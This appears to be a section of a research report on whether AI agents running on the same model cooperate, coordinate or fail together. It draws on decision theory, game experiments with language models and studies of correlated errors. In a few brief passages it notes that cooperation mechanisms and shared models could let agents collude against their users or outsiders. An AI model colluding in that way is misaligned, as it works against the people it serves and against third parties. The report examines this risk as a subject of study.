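### When an agent already knows its own inclination

A second argument for defecting works even if one accepts evidential decision theory. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed it in the 1980s to defend the theory, hoping to show that it gives the same answer as causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem. Some common cause must explain why the player's choice matches the prediction, or why two copies make the same choice. Eells argued that in a rational agent, this cause can affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore already has any evidence its choice could give it.

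Philosophers call this the tickle defense. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name by imagining a player whose little finger tickles whenever the million is in the box. A player who feels the tickle knows the million is there and learns nothing more about it by choosing.

In the earlier example of two copies, cooperating looked better to an agent that didn't know whether its policy cooperated 90 or 10 percent of the time. Suppose the agent now reads a log of a thousand earlier games and learns that the policy cooperates 90 percent of the time. Its copy will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, so *c* and *d* are both 0.9. Cooperating is now worth 1.8 points and defecting 2.8. If the agent had learned that the policy cooperates 10 percent of the time, the values would have been 0.2 and 1.2. Either way, evidential decision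 theory now recommends defecting.

Few agents will have such a log, but deliberation might have the same effect. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, argued that once a prisoner has finished deliberating and formed a preference, he knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting on it. The closest parallel in a language-model agent is probably the reasoning it writes before answering. Once it has written that defecting is better, it learns little more about its copy from giving the answer.

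Critics doubt that agents know themselves this well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis objected that some agents do not choose based on their beliefs and desires, or do not know what these are. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know its beliefs and desires but still be unsure how they produce its choice. Both objections seem plausible for language models, whose written reasoning may not reflect what produces their answers.

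Evidential decision theorists can also reply that the tickle comes too late to inform the decision, because an agent doesn't know its policy while it is still deliberating. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues, for example, don't know their own policies when they decide.

Whether the correlation survives deliberation depends on how deliberation works. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes an agent that calculates the value of each act, leans towards one, and then recalculates in light of that leaning. Brian Skyrms turned this kind of process into a mathematical model with two rules, which Huttegger sets out for Newcomb's problem. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, they are:

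1. The agent becomes more confident that it will cooperate whenever cooperating currently has the higher expected value, and less confident whenever defecting does.
2. The difference between *c* and *d* shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice.

Let *x* be the agent's current probability of cooperating, and suppose for illustration that *c* − *d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*). The difference is then 1 when *x* is 0.5 and 0 when the agent is certain of either choice. Cooperating is better when the difference exceeds 0.5, which happens when *x* is between about 0.15 and 0.85. An agent that starts in this range becomes more inclined to cooperate until *x* reaches about 0.85, then stops because defecting would look better at any higher value. An agent that starts below about 0.15 ends up certain to defect. So in this model, learning about its own inclinations doesn't always lead an agent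 to defect.

Huttegger objects to the second rule because an agent could know its inclinations fully and still be undecided. In Huttegger's version, the two conditional probabilities move closer together as deliberation continues, whichever option the agent is leaning towards, and stay equal once they meet. An agent facing Newcomb's problem may lean towards taking one box at first, but it eventually settles on taking both, which corresponds to defecting. Huttegger thinks the two theories can still conflict when an agent expects to carry out its decisions imperfectly.

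If Huttegger is right, cooperation that rests on evidential reasoning should become rarer as agents learn more about themselves. A model that reasons at length or sees records of its past games has more chance to discover its inclination than one that answers immediately, so it might be less willing to cooperate with a copy.

### Copies in different positions

Everything so far assumes that both copies face the same choice. In practice, interacting agents often have different prompts, principals and roles, like the buyer's and seller's agents in the used-car example. The two sides can then reach conflicting conclusions about what to do when they reason from their similarity.

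Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a version of the Trust Game that illustrates the problem. An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a trustee, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. The investor's payoff comes first:

| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Investor holds back** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

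Suppose that two copies of one model play investor and trustee, and each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will make the same choice as it does, where investing and sharing both count as cooperating. The investor expects 6 points from investing and 4.8 from holding back, so it invests. The trustee expects 6.8 points from sharing and 10.4 from keeping, so it keeps the money. The copies reasoned in the same way but made opposite choices, so the 60 percent estimate was wrong. The same happens for any estimate between 50 and 75 percent.

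Cooperation between copies is also harder when they serve different principals. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a likely setting in which agents from several providers, serving users with different goals, buy services from each other and negotiate agreements. The platform's designer may have little control over the agents' goals. One user may tell an agent to keep a supplier happy while another tells a copy of the same model to get the lowest possible price.

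### Look-alikes and selection

An agent that cooperates with anything that looks similar is easy to exploit. A user could give the same model an instruction to defect against copies, and a check of the weights would still show a match. The altered agent would get 3 points from each game with an unaltered copy, and the copy would get nothing.

Look-alikes would also tend to spread. Let *f* be the fraction of apparent copies that are really look-alikes. An agent that cooperates with all apparent copies averages 2(1 − *f*) points. A look-alike gets 3 points from the cooperators and 1 from other look-alikes, for an average of 3 − 2*f*. The look-alike is one point ahead at every value of *f*. If users keep switching to whichever agent scores higher, the cooperators disappear and everyone ends up with 1 point instead of 2.

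This argument is weaker if the similarity score measures what the agents will do in the game they are playing. In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, an agent that changes its policy also changes the score the other agent sees, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. A score based on shared weights, writing style or answers to unrelated questions does not protect against defection in this way. Tewolde reports that current language models respond similarly to scores from strategically meaningful tests and scores from arbitrary ones. An exploiter might therefore only need to do well on a test unrelated to cooperation.

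Training could have the same effect as selection by users, since learners that optimize their own payoffs often end up defecting. Tewolde and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies, one by Li and Shirado and one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which language models trained to reason behaved less cooperatively. Even if a developer trained a model to cooperate with its copies, later training on each agent's own score could undo that training.

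### What six models did in one-shot games

*CoopEval* tests how language models behave in social dilemmas with and without arrangements that make cooperation pay. Tewolde and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which they counted as two models. There were four dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used in this report.
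- The Traveler's Dilemma, with prices from 2 to 5, as in the previous section.
- A Public Goods game, in which three players each decide whether to contribute 1 point to a pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally, so everyone gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if none do. A lone free-rider gets 2.
- The Trust Game described above.

The researchers ran every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In the prompts, they used neutral labels for the actions and told each model to maximize its own points. Language models are poor at randomizing, so each model chose a probability for each action and the software drew an action from those probabilities.

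Without any special arrangement, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated regularly, about half the time in three of the games and about 20 percent of the time in Public Goods. The average score was 0.072 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Trust, social welfare and similar reasons to cooperate appeared in only a few of the written explanations, all from Gemini with reasoning.

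These results are good evidence about how the models treat strangers, but weaker evidence about how they would treat known copies. Some games paired a model with itself, but the prompts didn't identify the other player's model. The instruction to maximize points also favors defecting unless the model has some reason to think the two choices are linked. Kundu and colleagues gave models such a reason, and some still defected when told that their opponent was 100 percent similar.

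### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of arrangement, which they call cooperation mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with 80 percent probability after each round and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners every round and see their partners' recent games. In a fuller version they also see the records of those partners' earlier partners.
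- **Mediation.** Each model proposes a mediator that will act for anyone who delegates to it, and the models vote on the proposals. They then decide whether to delegate to the winner.
- **Contracts.** Each model proposes payments between players that depend on their actions. The models vote, and the winning contract takes effect if everyone accepts it.

All four can make cooperation rational for a selfish agent that follows causal decision theory. Suppose two players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Continuing to cooperate earns 2 points a round for an expected five rounds, or 10 points. Defecting now earns 3 points, followed by 1 point a round for an expected four rounds, or 7 in total. A contract might require a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points. Cooperating would then earn 2 points and defecting 1, whatever the other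 player did.

A mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Neither player then gains by refusing to delegate. The mediator creates a causal link between one player's choice and the other's, whereas evidential reasoners hope to get a link from similarity.

The researchers prove that each mechanism can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. (For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, future rounds must be likely enough.) Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that models will cooperate. In practice the mechanisms differed greatly:

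| Mechanism | Average score, four games | Average points, Prisoner's Dilemma | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 1.10 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 1.77 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | 1.41 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | 1.36 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.83 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 1.84 | 0.999 |

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. The average score was 0.587 when models played the same partner repeatedly, but 0.321 when partners changed and models had reputation records, or 0.227 when those records were fuller. In the Traveler's Dilemma, models averaged 3.08 points with a fixed partner and about 2.1 with changing ones, slightly less than with no cooperation mechanism. This drop matters for agents that deal mostly with strangers.

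The models seem to have had trouble using reputations. Their explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of cases, far more often than under the other mechanisms. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. They also tended to cooperate less when they had longer histories or when future rounds were more likely, although a greater chance of future rounds should strengthen the incentive to cooperate. The researchers tested only two versions of reputation. Tewolde suggests that models might do better if they could agree on a norm for interpreting each other's records.

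Contracts and mediation did better partly because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. But GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a sensible mediator, which lowered mediation's average score. In Stag Hunt, which the researchers ran as an extra check, both models still failed to cooperate reliably when contracts were available, possibly because the added step confused them.

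The last column of the table comes from a simulation of users switching to better-performing models. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of those that scored well against the current mix. With no mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o and most of the remaining cooperation. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favored models that cooperated with each other, and scores rose almost to the maximum. Whether selection on individual payoffs destroys cooperation therefore depends on whether the rules reward defecting. However, the simulation included only six existing models, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained new models specifically to exploit a mechanism.

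### Why change the game instead of the agents

Developers and users can also make agents more cooperative directly, by giving them a considerate persona or training them on moral decisions. Tewolde and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it works only if the people deploying the agents choose to do it, and in an open market no one can assume that every participant has given its agent the same moral instructions. An agent told to sacrifice its own payoff may also lose out to agents without such instructions, as GPT-4o did in the simulation.

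Mechanisms require less of the agents, who only have to pursue their own payoffs competently. In the experiments, models under the mechanisms most often justified their choices by citing their own payoffs and equilibrium play. But someone has to run the mediator or enforce the payments, and repetition works only if the same agents meet again. The researchers also warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude against outsiders.

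Tewolde treats similarity-based cooperation as another mechanism to compare with these four, which suggests a compromise between the two sides of the debate. A trustworthy similarity score could support cooperation as a mediator or a contract does, by leaving a defector worse off, whether or not the agents accept evidential decision theory. An agent's belief that it is facing a copy wouldn't have this effect on its own.

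### Cooperation learned by adapting to the other player

Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate in a repeated game, without a mediator, a contract or a shared model, when half of their practice games were against simple strategies drawn at random. The agents were small recurrent networks, which process a game round by round and carry forward a memory of it. They had the same design and training method, but each had its own weights and learned from its own rewards. Each payoff was 1 point lower than the corresponding payoff in this report.

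The researchers traced the cooperation to a surprising source. They trained the agents in separate stages to see how it developed:

1. An agent that practiced only against random fixed strategies learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and play the best response to it.
2. The researchers froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, steering the adaptable agent into cooperating on terms that favored the extorter.
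3. They then paired two extorters. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and further training reinforced the change until they mostly cooperated with each other.

In the full experiment, practice against varied opponents kept the agents adaptable, which made them open to pressure from each other. When the researchers told each agent at the start of a game who its opponent was, the agents no longer had to work that out from play. They ended up defecting, even though they knew they were facing another learning agent.

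The agents were somewhat alike, since they shared a design and a training method. One of the two training methods used a network that predicted both the agent's own actions and its opponent's, similar to the approach in Meulemans and colleagues' work on embedded agents. But the second method was ordinary reinforcement learning that treated the other player as part of the environment, and it also produced cooperation in the mixed group. Cooperation therefore doesn't seem to require reasoning about similarity.

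The result was less stable with ordinary reinforcement learning. Pairs of extorters trained this way moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because they already adapt to what they read and are trained on varied material, but the researchers didn't test any language models. This process also requires many rounds in which to put pressure on the other player, so it wouldn't help two copies that meet only once.

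## The case that shared models mainly make failures coincide

The third view is that agents running on one model tend to act alike whatever they believe about each other, which helps when the agents need to match and hurts when they need to differ. Causal and evidential decision theorists can both accept this, because it does not depend on whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, the question that divides the first two views.

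Shared models can cause trouble even if they fail no more often than separate ones. Suppose ten firms use agents that each fail on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, at least one agent fails on about 10 percent of days, but all ten almost never fail together. If the agents share a model and fail only when it does, all ten fail on the same 1 percent of days. The average number of failures is the same either way. The shared model is worse if losses grow faster than the number of firms affected, for example because the firms could otherwise cover for each other.

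### From hiring algorithms to bank regulators

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock.

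In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the next name on the shared list. If it instead ranked the candidates independently, it might hire someone the algorithm had underrated.

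Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the algorithm can leave both firms worse off even though it is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. Their proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

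Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which the two firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma in deciding whether to use the algorithm. Each gains by using it whatever the other does, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are modest. With three candidates and two firms, sharing a ranking makes the hires worth about 4 percent less than if each firm had used its own. In an example with three firms, each firm's expected payoff falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They also construct cases in which monoculture makes the total value of the hires negative, and others in which sharing a ranking makes no difference or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk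 to overall welfare.

A separate concern is that the same applicants could be rejected everywhere. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar, but it was rare for all of them to reject the same person. Changing the prompt produced some variety even within a single model.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) extend the concern from ranking tools to agents. They warn that agents built on the same few models will share biases, security holes and ways of failing. Overlapping training data and training on text written by other models could make this worse. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a wider range of models, watching for correlated behavior and releasing model updates gradually.

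Financial regulators have similar worries. The European Systemic Risk Board monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the board's Advisory Scientific Committee, ranks "model uniformity" third among 11 features of AI that could create or amplify such threats. It describes three ways this could happen:

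- A flaw in a widely used model, or a corrupt data update, could make many institutions fail at the same time. Traditional stress tests, which look at how much banks owe each other, would not capture this well.
- Institutions whose models interpret news in the same way would react to it in the same way, which would amplify swings in the market.
- The discovery that a popular model was faulty could itself cause a rush to abandon positions based on its advice.

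Cecchetti and colleagues point out that none of this is entirely new, because risk managers already learn from the same textbooks and four suppliers have more than half of the market for risk-management systems. They rank each feature by how many sources of systemic risk it contributes to (four out of five for model uniformity), not by how severe the effects would be. The ranking is based on the committee's judgment rather than new measurements. For AI risks in general, they propose adjusting banks' capital and liquidity requirements, improving the circuit breakers that halt trading, and labeling financial products that use AI.

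### Games that reward matching and games that reward difference

Two simple games separate the benefits of similarity from its costs. In a pure coordination game, two players choose from the same list of options, and each gets 1 point if their choices match and nothing otherwise. In a pure divergence game, each gets 1 point if their choices differ. The players' interests never conflict in either game. In Chicken, by contrast, the players want to differ but disagree about who should give way.

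Two copies that give the same fixed answer always score 1 in the coordination game and 0 in the divergence game. To do better at diverging, they need to randomize. If both choose uniformly among *k* options, they still collide one time in *k*, the lowest rate possible for two agents that have the same policy and choose independently. Two different agents could avoid collisions entirely if one always chose heads and the other always chose tails, but copies with the same prompt have no basis for deciding which of them should choose heads.

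Copies of an agent make the same choice more often when the agent favors some options over others. If an agent names its favorite city half the time and otherwise picks evenly among ten others, two copies of it will name the same city 27.5 percent of the time.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiring example to show the loss a collision can cause. Half of all applicants are productive, and two firms each have jobs for a quarter of the applicants. Everyone applies to both firms; half prefer one firm and half prefer the other. Each firm has an AI agent that reads either CVs or cover letters. The two sources are equally informative, since each gives an applicant a score of 1 if they are productive and 0 if not, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

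If both agents read CVs, they give each applicant the same score, so the same people get offers from both firms. Each firm hires half of them, so it has to make offers to half of all applicants to fill its jobs. This requires a cutoff score of 0.5. About 69 percent of productive applicants score above it, compared with 31 percent of unproductive ones, so 69 percent of the people hired are productive.

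If one agent reads CVs and the other reads cover letters, their errors are independent, so fewer applicants get two offers. Each firm can then fill its jobs with offers to only about 31 percent of applicants. The cutoff rises to about 1.05, and 73 percent of hires are productive.

Both firms therefore want their agents to read different sources, and neither cares which agent reads which source. Two copies of a model that always favors CVs will get the worse result every time. If each copy chooses a source at random, they will pick the same source half the time, and on average 71 percent of hires will be productive.

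### Sixteen models and 301 people

Ballestero and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out how language models and people play these games. They asked 16 language models and 301 people in the United States to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city, a color or a positive number. There were three versions of the task, which the researchers call arms:

- In the picking arm, any valid answer would do.
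- In the coordination arm, participants were rewarded for giving the same answer as another participant of their own kind.
- In the divergence arm, they were rewarded for giving a different one.

Each person took part in only one arm. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were simply told that there was a reward. Each model answered every question 50 times in each arm, with no memory of its earlier answers. The researchers then calculated how often two answers to the same question agreed:

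| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of the same model were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. The models did respond to the incentives. They said 1 only about 6 percent of the time when asked for any positive number, but 79 percent of the time when trying to match. When trying to differ, many of the models wrote that they should choose something obscure, but two copies probably have similar ideas about what counts as obscure.

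When rewarded for differing, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11 percent of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as when rewarded for matching. Even the best model did worse than people. All 16 models were available by November 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways of making the models' answers more varied:

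- **Mixing models.** Pairing different models reduced agreement in all three arms. It cut collisions in the divergence arm from 27 to 8 percent, but also cut successful matches in the coordination arm from 72 to 52 percent.
- **Personas.** The researchers told models to answer as people with particular ages, jobs and backgrounds, which they took from the human participants. This made copies behave more like people, but they still did worse than people at diverging. When the researchers looked at all pairs of models, personas made matching harder without making diverging easier.
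- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random a model's output is. Raising it reduced agreement in every arm, and lowering it had the opposite effect. Even at the highest settings, copies diverged less successfully than people.
- **Listing before choosing.** The researchers asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Two copies that did this agreed 12 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the same models in the ordinary divergence arm.

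The last result shows that the models knew plenty of valid answers and could spread their choices more widely than they did. They still didn't randomize evenly, since two perfectly random choices from a list of 100 would match only 1 percent of the time. (Some categories, such as months, have far fewer options.)

The original prompts described the other player only as another language model. When the researchers told models they were playing an identical copy, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the coordination arm and fell by 2.0 points in the divergence arm. The models' written reasoning changed more than their answers. They mentioned copies much more often, and when they were rewarded for giving different answers, they wrote more about randomizing.

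This small effect supports the third view, at least for these games, because the models' built-in similarity mattered far more than what they knew about the other player. It doesn't show how models would react to the same information in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where interests conflict. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also had identical models play single-round games. According to a summary in *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), the models knew they were facing copies and did well when their interests were the same, but several did worse than the Nash equilibrium in games that rewarded difference.

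### Crowds of copies

When many agents compete for something limited, the damage depends on how many of them share a model. Chong and colleagues studied this with the Minority Game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides. Players on the less crowded side gain a point and the rest lose one. They tested groups of 11 agents with different mixes of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The agents could see which side had won the last three rounds, but not which models the others used.

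A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points per round more than the Flash-Lite agents around it. Pro agents had no such advantage in groups with two or three of them, and in groups with six they scored 0.33 points less than the Flash-Lite agents. Eleven players tossing coins would lose an average of about 0.25 points per player per round, because the larger side always loses. Groups made up entirely of Flash-Lite, the weaker model, did about as well as chance, losing 0.26, while all-Pro groups lost 0.40.

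Chong and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple model. Suppose the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side. A stronger agent that notices this can profit by choosing the other side, but if enough agents do the same, that side becomes the crowded one. The researchers estimated that Flash-Lite agents chose their favored side 54 percent of the time and that a Pro agent chose the opposite side 74 percent of the time. If *f* is the fraction of Pro agents, the two tendencies cancel out when

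0.08 × (1 − *f*) = 0.47 × *f*,

which gives an *f* of about 14 percent, or between one and two agents out of 11. In the experiment, the advantage disappeared at about 13 percent. The close match is partly luck, since the prediction could have been anywhere from 7 to 25 percent given how little data there was.

The Pro agents could have avoided the loss by dividing themselves between the two sides. The researchers calculate that six Pro agents that split optimally would have scored 0.36 points more than the others. To help, the researchers gave every agent a private random number each round. This made the Pro agents' choices less correlated in two of the three mixtures where the researchers could compare them, but it didn't restore their advantage, and few of the agents' choices seemed to follow the number.

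The experiment was small, with one to three runs of each mixture, so the lone Pro agent's advantage could easily be chance. The reversal also doesn't show that stronger models are worse at this game. Any six agents with a shared habit would lose, because six out of 11 is a majority whichever side they choose.

Shared information can also cause crowding. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running on one model chose a road after receiving a daily broadcast. When the researchers added a warning to the broadcast, the agents crowded onto one road even though an agent would have done better by switching. In experiments with 480 people in 36 groups, all-human groups stayed close to an even split, while people who shared the roads with agents increasingly used the road the agents avoided. Enough people may therefore offset some of the crowding.

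Financial markets raise the same problem. Ballestero and colleagues quote a 2023 warning from Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that traders might herd if they all got their signal from one base model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tests a version of this idea in simulated markets with language models as traders. When the models relied on the same misleading information, the market could be less stable than one with only random traders. More capable models made more correlated choices, so improving each trader could make the whole market riskier. These simulations support the European report's concern about herding, but they don't show how much real trading depends on shared models.

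### When similarity is an asset

One objection is that many tasks reward matching. Agents that have to agree on a meeting place, a file format or the meaning of a hint do better if they think alike. Copies in the coordination arm matched more than twice as often as people, and the Hanabi agents scored far better with copies of themselves than with agents from other training runs. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that systems built on the same base model may reason about each other more easily. But the same ability could help agents collude against their users or third parties.

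Agents that share a base model can still fail to coordinate if later training teaches them incompatible rules. Hammond and colleagues simulated drivers making way for emergency vehicles, using agents based on GPT-3.5. Ordinary versions failed to clear a path in 2 out of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one version to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together, these two versions failed in 31 out of 40 simulations.

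Whether to use different models therefore depends on the task. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, replacing copies of one model with different models lowered agreement by 20 percentage points when agents were rewarded for matching and by 19 points when they were rewarded for differing. A single model might suit a team of agents working on one piece of software, while several might be better for firms screening the same applicants.

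Better randomization could reduce this tradeoff. Copies able to randomize well could still settle on an obvious answer when they needed to match, and could spread out when they needed to differ. But better randomization wouldn't protect them from an outage or from a mistake built into the model they share. Using different models would help more with those problems, though not completely. Ballestero and colleagues cite evidence that different models also tend to make the same mistakes.

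## How alike the choices of same-model and different-model agents are

All three views depend on how strongly the agents' choices are correlated. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this. In the earlier example, two unrelated agents that each defect 95 percent of the time match in 90.5 percent of games.

### Agreement beyond chance

The usual correction asks how far two agents get from chance towards perfect agreement:

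(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated agents with the same habits would match. The score is 0 for agents that match only as often as expected and 1 for agents that always match. If the two habitual defectors match in 95 percent of games and their expected agreement is 0.905, their score is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

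When both agents cooperate equally often, this score equals *c* − *d*, the difference that decides whether evidential decision theory recommends cooperating. The two defectors disagree in 5 percent of games, so each cooperates alone in 2.5 percent and both cooperate in another 2.5 percent. If one cooperates, the other does so half the time. If one defects, the other cooperates only 2.6 percent of the time. The difference is again 0.47, just under the 0.5 that the theory requires in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents with weaker habits reach that threshold at much lower levels of raw agreement:

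| How often each agent defects | Agreement expected by chance | Agreement needed for a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 68% | 84% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95.25% |

The score also depends on the situations in which researchers compare the agents. Suppose a model always cooperates on half of a set of prompts and always defects on the rest. Two copies score 1 over the whole set because their choices change with the prompt in the same way. But a high score is not enough for the evidential argument, because the tickle defense still applies to an agent that already knows how its model answers the current prompt.

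*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports an extreme case from matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Even when Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, it made the same choice in all 40 replies for 65 of 72 versions of one player's prompt. On those prompts, two copies of Gemma 4 would agree every time, but so would Gemma 4 and any unrelated program that always picked that option. Expected agreement is then 100 percent, so the score is undefined.

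### Shared mistakes

Most large comparisons of language models use exam questions. Good models will agree on many right answers, so it is more informative to check whether they make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Both rates were lower on a Hugging Face leaderboard, at 42 and 13 percent, because most of its questions had ten options. After correcting for chance, the results for the two leaderboards are much closer, at 0.40 and 0.34.

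Even the corrected figures may overstate how many flaws the models share. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and a mistake in the answer key would make accurate models look as if they had failed together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Whatever the cause of these shared mistakes, combining models did not remove them. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

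*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts the chance-corrected score to exam answers. Its measure bases expected agreement on the two models' accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two nearly undecided models don't count as completely disagreeing just because their top choices differ.

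Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. Nine models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

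GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini come from three different companies, but their errors on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes had a mean correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation probably comes from the events themselves, because when something unlikely happens, even careful forecasters with no flaw in common will all be wrong. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters' errors followed a similar pattern across question categories, so the models may have learned some of their biases from text that people wrote.

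### How much a shared family or model adds

Models from one developer make more similar mistakes than models from different developers, but the size of the difference varies. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture with another 7.6 points. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often.

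Models from different developers can also be closely related. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the HELM questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Choosing models from different families may do little to prevent shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to infer from the internal activity of 15 open models whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, errors were more correlated within families (0.36) than across them (0.26), but pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim only slightly more often than pairs from different families (9.8 percent of the time, compared with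 8.9 percent). With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two models each accept a fraction *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept the same claim with probability

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose each model accepts a false claim 20 percent of the time. Both would accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time if their errors were independent, 8.2 percent with a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8 percent with a correlation of 0.36. Replacing one model with a less accurate model from another family could easily cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found rates from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

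Running the same model several times adds even less independent judgment. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters under the standard formula *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*), where *N* is the number of forecasters and *r* is the correlation among them. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 percent.

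The 0.68 here and the 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini come from different questions and different ways of measuring errors, so they don't show that copies are less alike than models from different companies.

Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation gives a fairer comparison. Each firm used a model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would be expected to get no interview. When the firms used models chosen at random, about 20 percent got none. Restricting firms to one company's models raised that share somewhat. If all the firms used a single ranking, it would be 75 percent. On this task, then, switching from one company's models to copies of a single model would raise the share much more than switching from randomly chosen models to one company's models did.

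### Open-ended answers

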